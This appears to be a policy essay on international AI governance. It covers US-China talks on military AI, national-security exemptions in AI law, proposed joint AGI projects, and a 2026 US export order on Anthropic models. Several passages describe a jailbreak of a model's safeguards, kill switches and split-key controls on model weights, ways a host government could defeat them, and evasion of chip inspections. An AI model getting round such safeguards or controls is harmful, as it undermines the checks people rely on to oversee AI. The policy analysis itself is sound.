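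In November Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen. On the 20th the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decisions AI makes. He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. On the 19th, however, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint written declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", as Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reported.

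Bessent's description is vague. "Any military decisions" is much broader than "major military actions", and he did not define what makes an action major. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in The Straits Times, also quotes him as saying that no major operation should begin without a human being involved. A general who orders an attack by a thousand autonomous drones is involved in launching it, even if nobody approves the individual targets. If that counts as human involvement, the understanding would allow the weapons that most countries in Geneva wanted to restrict. The United States helped to block binding rules there the day after Bessent spoke, which suggests that it did not think it had promised much.

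Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, supports the understanding but told VOA that it needs to state clearly which decisions stay with humans. Otherwise, commanders under the pressure of war may rely on whatever the machine recommends. He also thinks there are too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. The two governments could work on such scenarios together without revealing much about their weapons.

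### Do exemptions hollow out the rules?

Critics argue that exemptions exclude the activities where people most need protection. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the convention's national security clause a "blanket exemption", which covers private companies as well as the state. ECNL (2023), a civil society organisation, pointed to existing human rights treaties as an alternative, because they let governments restrict some rights for national security, but only if the restriction has a clear basis in law and is necessary and proportionate.

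The convention's drafters could point to their explanatory report, which says that national security activities that interfere with human rights must still be lawful, necessary and proportionate under existing treaties. States escape only the convention's own safeguards, such as risk assessments and an oversight body. Losing those safeguards matters because a person harmed by a secret system may never learn enough to bring a case under the older treaties.

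The exemptions also give governments a reason to use security language. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) stresses how hard it is to separate national security, which the AI Act exempts, from public security, which it covers. A system for watching suspected terrorists could plausibly belong to either. A government that calls it a national security system escapes the Act, so the label has a direct legal effect whether or not it persuades the public. The article also argues that the exemption contradicts earlier EU case law. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a government could not escape EU law merely by saying that a measure protected national security.

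Defenders of exemptions say that governments would not join without them. The Council of Europe's convention, which leaves out military uses, supports this argument only weakly. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Israel and Japan, and some of these would probably have stayed away from a treaty that covered defence. But only the EU has ratified the convention, which needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council member states, to take effect. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) relays the lawyer Mujib Jimoh's description of it as "expressive hard law", a treaty that is binding in form but for now mainly lets governments display their support.

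The terms rivals have accepted provide a better argument for respecting security interests. The United States and China both affirmed human control of nuclear weapons and agreed to report AI incidents because an accident could hurt either of them, and neither had to give up an advantage. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the results of September 2026 may be close to the most the two countries can agree on, since China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. Trump has also said that his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation", so an appeal to the common good alone is unlikely to persuade his government.

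This does not justify exemptions as broad as the present ones. Armed forces have good reasons to hide how a weapon works, but much weaker reasons not to tell an independent national body that they have tested it. If such a body had access to classified information, governments could be required to show it that an exemption was necessary without making the details public. This would help citizens and allies and make it harder to avoid ordinary oversight by citing "security", though it would not satisfy a rival, which would want its own evidence.

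Major powers have also accepted a binding ban on a weapon before most armies had it. In 1995 the parties to the convention under which autonomous weapons are now being discussed agreed by consensus to prohibit lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. The United States, Russia and China later joined the ban. They gave up little, because armies had other ways to disable soldiers and did not depend on such lasers. Autonomous weapons are far more useful, especially where an enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its operator. Campaigners say that drones able to strike on their own have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widespread, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). If they become widespread before 2028, governments will be asking their armed forces to give up weapons they already rely on, which is much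 harder than agreeing not to adopt them.

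## Proposals for joint AI programmes and their obstacles

Even if rivals kept every limit on military AI that they have accepted so far, each would still build its own systems. Some researchers want several states to develop the most advanced AI together, or at least share ownership of it, but no government has adopted any of their plans. The plans differ most on who would control the AI once it worked, a question the British and American governments left open in 1943 and later fell out over.

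### An Intelsat for AGI

The most detailed plan is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which bases the project's structure on Intelsat. It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Members would need the project's permission to train any model with more than 10²⁷ calculations, roughly fifty times what OpenAI used for GPT-4. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than those that would otherwise happen.

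The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that kept the rules, and later members could buy the remaining 23%. Companies could buy shares too, but only countries would vote. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could usually decide alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

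The plan's draft treaty leaves out the requirement for six founders and requires only two-thirds of the votes for major decisions. If companies bought the whole 23% and could not vote, the United States would hold at least 52 of the remaining 77 shares, or 67.5%. It could then make even major decisions alone, unless the negotiators fixed its voting share at 52%.

Forethought also wants physical safeguards against an American takeover. The project would encrypt its model weights and give each founder a piece, so that nobody could decrypt them without six founders. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and every founder's leaders would have access to kill switches in the data centres. These measures might not be enough, because a model has to be decrypted somewhere to run, and a government that controlled the building would have time to attack the chips or disable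 the switches.

The treaty would be temporary, like Intelsat's first agreements. Members would replace it within five years of achieving AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's European members gained bargaining power while they waited because their own technology improved, but partners in an AGI project might lose it, since the United States could have had day-to-day control of the technology for five years. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of this work as closer to work in progress than Forethought's usual publications and says Forethought does not currently plan to take it further.

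### Other designs

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies, modelled on the F-35 fighter programme. Lockheed Martin leads that programme, and partner countries in three tiers pay different amounts for different degrees of access. Belfield expects the American government to make the decisions after consulting its partners, who could object or leave. The United States would host and secure the computing centre. Partners would use the finished models over the internet, or licensed bodies would receive copies to run in their own countries, much as an enrichment plant ships fuel to power stations.

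The F-35's history shows that junior partners can expect limited control. In 2009 the United States refused to give any of them the aircraft's sensitive software code, although Britain had pressed hard for more control. Ten years later it expelled Turkey for buying a Russian air-defence system. But the programme has delivered more than a thousand aircraft, and the other partners have stayed.

People use "CERN for AI" to describe several plans, from a European research centre to a laboratory open to every country. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) asks how such a laboratory would prevent theft if its staff came from all over the world and perhaps had diplomatic protection. CERN can ignore this problem because it publishes its results. He also points out that founding a joint laboratory would not stop companies or governments from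 running competing projects.

Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) in 2023 as the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a moratorium on advanced AI development by everyone else, though work on narrower AI could continue. The plan is close to the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946, and it would face the same difficulty in getting rivals to join. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis deliberately did not address political feasibility.

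Bostrom would rely on company shares instead of a new international body. In his "open global investment" model, one or more companies develop AGI under the laws of their home country, and people and governments everywhere can buy shares. Rival states would then have something to lose from sabotaging the project. To discourage the home government from seizing the company, foreign governments could use cryptographic keys to send regular signals to the company's data centres. The machines would stop if enough governments withheld their signals, but no country could stop them alone.

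Bostrom argues that this would spread ownership more evenly than an American state project. On the Gini scale, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 is one person owning everything, he puts world share ownership at about 0.90 to 0.92. A project belonging equally to all Americans and to nobody else would score 0.96. But people can own most of a company's shares without controlling it. In his example, 99% of the shares are class A, with one vote each, and 1% are class C, with 1,000 votes each, which gives the class C holders about 91% of the votes. Ideally, he would spread voting rights widely too, but founders and the home government would have good reasons to resist.

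AI 2040's *Plan A*, by Thomas Larsen and five colleagues, rejects the single project. In their scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, so governments can see what others are doing and dozens of companies can catch up with the leaders. The two countries also deliberately remain able to destroy each other's computing power. Larsen and his colleagues recommend this scenario but do not expect it to happen. *Plan A* involves much more sharing than the other plans but needs no joint laboratory, so it is closer to an agreement on limits and inspection than to a joint programme.

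| Design | Members | Ownership and votes | Model weights | Military use | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders, others by invitation | US 52%; extra tests for major decisions | Encrypted and split among founders | No general ban; aims to prevent "destabilising" uses | Benefits if they stop frontier training, otherwise no AI trade |
| Allied partnership | US, allies and companies | Shared funding, US decides | In the US, perhaps with licensed copies | US likely to benefit most | Possible later agreements with rivals |
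| CERN for AI | Europe, allies or all countries | Member states | Unsettled | Usually a civil project | Depends on the version |
| MAGIC | Signatory states | Collective | One highly secure institution | No separate advanced military AI | No advanced AI of their own |
| Open global investment | Shareholders worldwide | By share class | The company, perhaps in several countries | Home government likely to want full access | Can buy shares |
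| Plan A | US, China and others | Many separate companies | No single project | No secret AI research | Can catch up using public research |

### The case for a national project

In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for an AI Manhattan Project. It recommended long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for their supplies. General Groves worked with DuPont in a similar way on the original Manhattan Project, but DuPont did not already own the technology.

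A national project would have fewer people to vet than a joint one and no partners to consult. Belfield compares private, national and allied projects on seven qualities and ranks the national one first for security. He ranks the allied one first for legitimacy, safety and three other qualities, but last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and which project is best overall depends largely on how much weight one gives to feasibility.

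In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang replied to the Manhattan Project idea by arguing that China would respond if the United States tried to build a decisive weapon. China could steal the work, sabotage the data centres with cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, bomb them, and the United States could do the same to China. They called this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction" and thought it could deter both sides from trying to dominate.

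The threat to attack a rival's AI project is plausible, but it is an unreliable basis for stability. During the Cold War each side could detect a missile launch, whereas nobody knows in advance which training run will produce an AI that gives a decisive advantage. A government might attack too early or miss the run that mattered.

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, argues from the commission's own assumptions that the race itself risks war and loss of control, and that superintelligence could undermine democracy in the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman therefore recommend cooperation, while Hendrycks and his colleagues would go on competing under the threat of sabotage. Both replies to the commission are stronger against a crash programme than against ordinary public spending on AI, which would give rivals much less reason for alarm.

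### Where the nuclear analogy fails

These arguments rely heavily on the 1940s, but AI in 2026 differs from atomic energy in 1945 in ways that matter for a joint programme. The American government paid for the bomb and owned the plants, whereas private companies own today's leading AI models and can raise huge sums themselves. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland, 2026) reports that investors valued Anthropic alone at $965 billion. Belfield thinks that buying out the leading companies would cost trillions of dollars, and that seizing them would meet strong legal and political opposition.

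Another obstacle is that AI already has customers. In 1946 nobody sold atomic electricity, so an international monopoly would have taken little from anyone. Anthropic's Fable 5 model had reached hundreds of millions of people by June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A government that moved such a model into a joint programme would have to decide what would happen to its users.

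A partner leaving a joint AI project could take a copy of the finished model, whereas a partner leaving the Manhattan Project could not take its factories. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, at which it could probably stop theft by criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Spies from a rival state are harder to stop. However, someone who steals a model still needs many chips to run it at scale.

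The supply of AI chips is easier to control than the supply of uranium was. Belfield finds that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Low-grade uranium ore is abundant, but no country can quickly replace the Dutch machines that print the most advanced chips. The states that host these companies could refuse to supply anyone who broke an agreement. It is harder to control the large numbers of chips already in commercial data centres, which customers can use from another country.

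Inspectors could easily find the largest sites but would struggle to know what happened inside them. Belfield expects a leading training run in 2030 to need about five gigawatts, as much power as a city of a million people. He describes a proposal to send a cryptographic puzzle to random chips. A chip busy with a secret training run might respond too late, and the inspector would learn nothing about its other work. But a government could split a run across smaller sites. In one experiment with a small model, this made training only 1.7 to 2.3 times slower, which a determined cheater might accept.

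Finally, no event comparable to Hiroshima has convinced leaders and the public of AI's power, which probably makes an ambitious agreement less likely for now. Such a demonstration might not help much, though, since Stalin responded to Hiroshima by starting a crash programme to build a bomb. If the best chance for international control of atomic energy came before Hiroshima, waiting for an AI disaster before seeking an agreement would be dangerous and a poor strategy.

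### What Washington did in 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for everyone. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

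The government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the warning to the government came from Amazon. Anthropic said that the flaws the method exposed were minor and that other public models could find them too. The government eased some restrictions on Mythos on 26 June and lifted the rest four days later. Ghaffary and Eastland write that Anthropic promised in return to address security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models.

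The suspension lasted only eighteen days, and the dispute was about safeguards, not allies. But the order made no exception for the British, Canadians or any other ally, so a joint laboratory with staff from nine countries could not have kept working under it. The episode also shows a weakness in Bostrom's model, which he partly anticipated. Anthropic had filed for a stock-market listing on 1 June, less than two weeks before its home government cut off every foreign user. Foreign shareholders would have kept their claim on the profits but lost access to the technology.

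In November BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, announced a rule to stop foreign companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Those chips alone would take decades to perform the 10²⁷ calculations in Forethought's plan, so the rule applies to customers far too small to train a frontier model by themselves.

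The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exemption for users headquartered in the United States. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rule removed a Biden-era control on exporting model weights. The government had never enforced that control, and had shown with the June order that it could restrict a model by letter without it.

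The rule, which BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote, took effect on 19 November, the day Trump, Xi and Putin issued their declaration on nuclear war. A day later the treasury secretary described the understanding with China on military AI. The American government evidently sees no contradiction between talking to China about accidents and denying it computing power.

BIS says that the United States wants the whole world to adopt American technology for "legitimate commercial purposes", which offers other countries a role as customers. Chinese officials speak more of common development. In July 2025 the premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organisation and warned against AI becoming an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China has good reason to say this while it is behind in AI and short of chips, and the proposal did not include an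 offer to pool its best models. Neither government mentioned a commitment to slow AI development when describing the agreements of September and November 2026.

### Concentrated power and the countries left out

A joint project that achieved a monopoly would give a few people enormous power. Forethought considers it possible that the first project to build AGI would in effect become a world government. It still prefers a coalition of democracies to a single country, because each partner would fear the others and insist on checks. It also argues that few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so relying on the typical leader in a group is safer than relying on any one of them. This argument works best when the partners have similar influence. In Forethought's own plan, the American president would have far more influence than the other eight leaders, and the allies would depend mainly on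 their kill switches.

AI 2040 proposes avoiding a monopoly by spreading the technology. Larsen and his colleagues fear that the winner of a race would have the world's only superintelligent systems for some months and could use them to take control. Having dozens of companies at the frontier would make that harder, but it would also give thieves more targets and create more places where an accident could happen. Plan A therefore depends on inspection working well across many sites.

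A project without China might also provoke China. Belfield writes that a rival that could not win would have to accept American dominance, negotiate, or threaten escalation. He thinks including allies would make a project less frightening, because the United States could not easily persuade them all to join a surprise attack in secret. He also wants the project to have a clear enough lead to slow down for safety work, but a lead that big would alarm Beijing.

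Taiwan makes the conflict sharper. Belfield includes it as a partner because it manufactures the most advanced chips. Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. Leaving it out might reassure Beijing, but it would also deny a say to the place the project depends on for its hardware.

### Three levels of ambition

An allied project is politically possible, but the allies would probably get access without much control. They already share intelligence with the United States, and the November rule treats chip designers from Taiwan and a list of trusted countries better than others. Dutch lithography machines and Asian chip factories also give the allies leverage, but Belfield doubts that they would use it, because the East Asian allies rely on American protection against China. American companies have also found investors without allied governments'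 help, which weakens the argument for sharing costs. More likely, allies would host data centres, test models and buy early access.

Forethought thinks shared control would become more likely if American leaders expected AI to start improving itself very rapidly. But the United States excluded Britain from the Manhattan Project in early 1943, and a government that believed it was about to build AGI alone might also shut its partners out.

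A joint US-China project looks out of reach for the foreseeable future. Belfield calls it "neither feasible nor desirable", mainly because the two countries are military rivals and might steal each other's work. Bostrom also considers it a remote prospect. Under Forethought's plan, China could buy a minority share, but to qualify for benefits it would first have to prove that it had stopped unauthorised frontier training. This repeats the staging problem of 1946, in which the weaker side had to expose itself first. China would also have to rely on chips from a government that had just made them harder to obtain.

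An agreement like Plan A, under which both countries kept their own developers, is somewhat easier to imagine, but it would still need enforcement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. He argues that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations unless each side held a key that could halt the other's chips. He suggests letting a country withdraw with four months' notice, because the fastest-built large data centre so far took about four months. That gives the others time to respond, but years of restraint could still end within four months.

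Narrow cooperation on safety is the most realistic option, and it already exists among allies. Anthropic says Britain's AI Security Institute helped to test Fable's safeguards before its release. The planned US-China exchange of testing practices could be a start between rivals, but it would run into trouble over jailbreaks because attackers could also use a full description of one. In the June dispute, American officials gave even Anthropic few details of the jailbreak that worried them, so they would be very unlikely to share those details with China.

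The two governments could begin with work that gives neither an advantage, such as methods for checking what a chip is doing or tests on older models that anyone can download. Belfield suggests that a project could also share edited versions of its risk assessments with a rival. This would let engineers work together up to a fixed boundary, as the measuring hole beside a nuclear test did. It would give both sides practice in checking each other's claims, which they would need before attempting anything larger, but it would not slow the race or share the benefits of AI.
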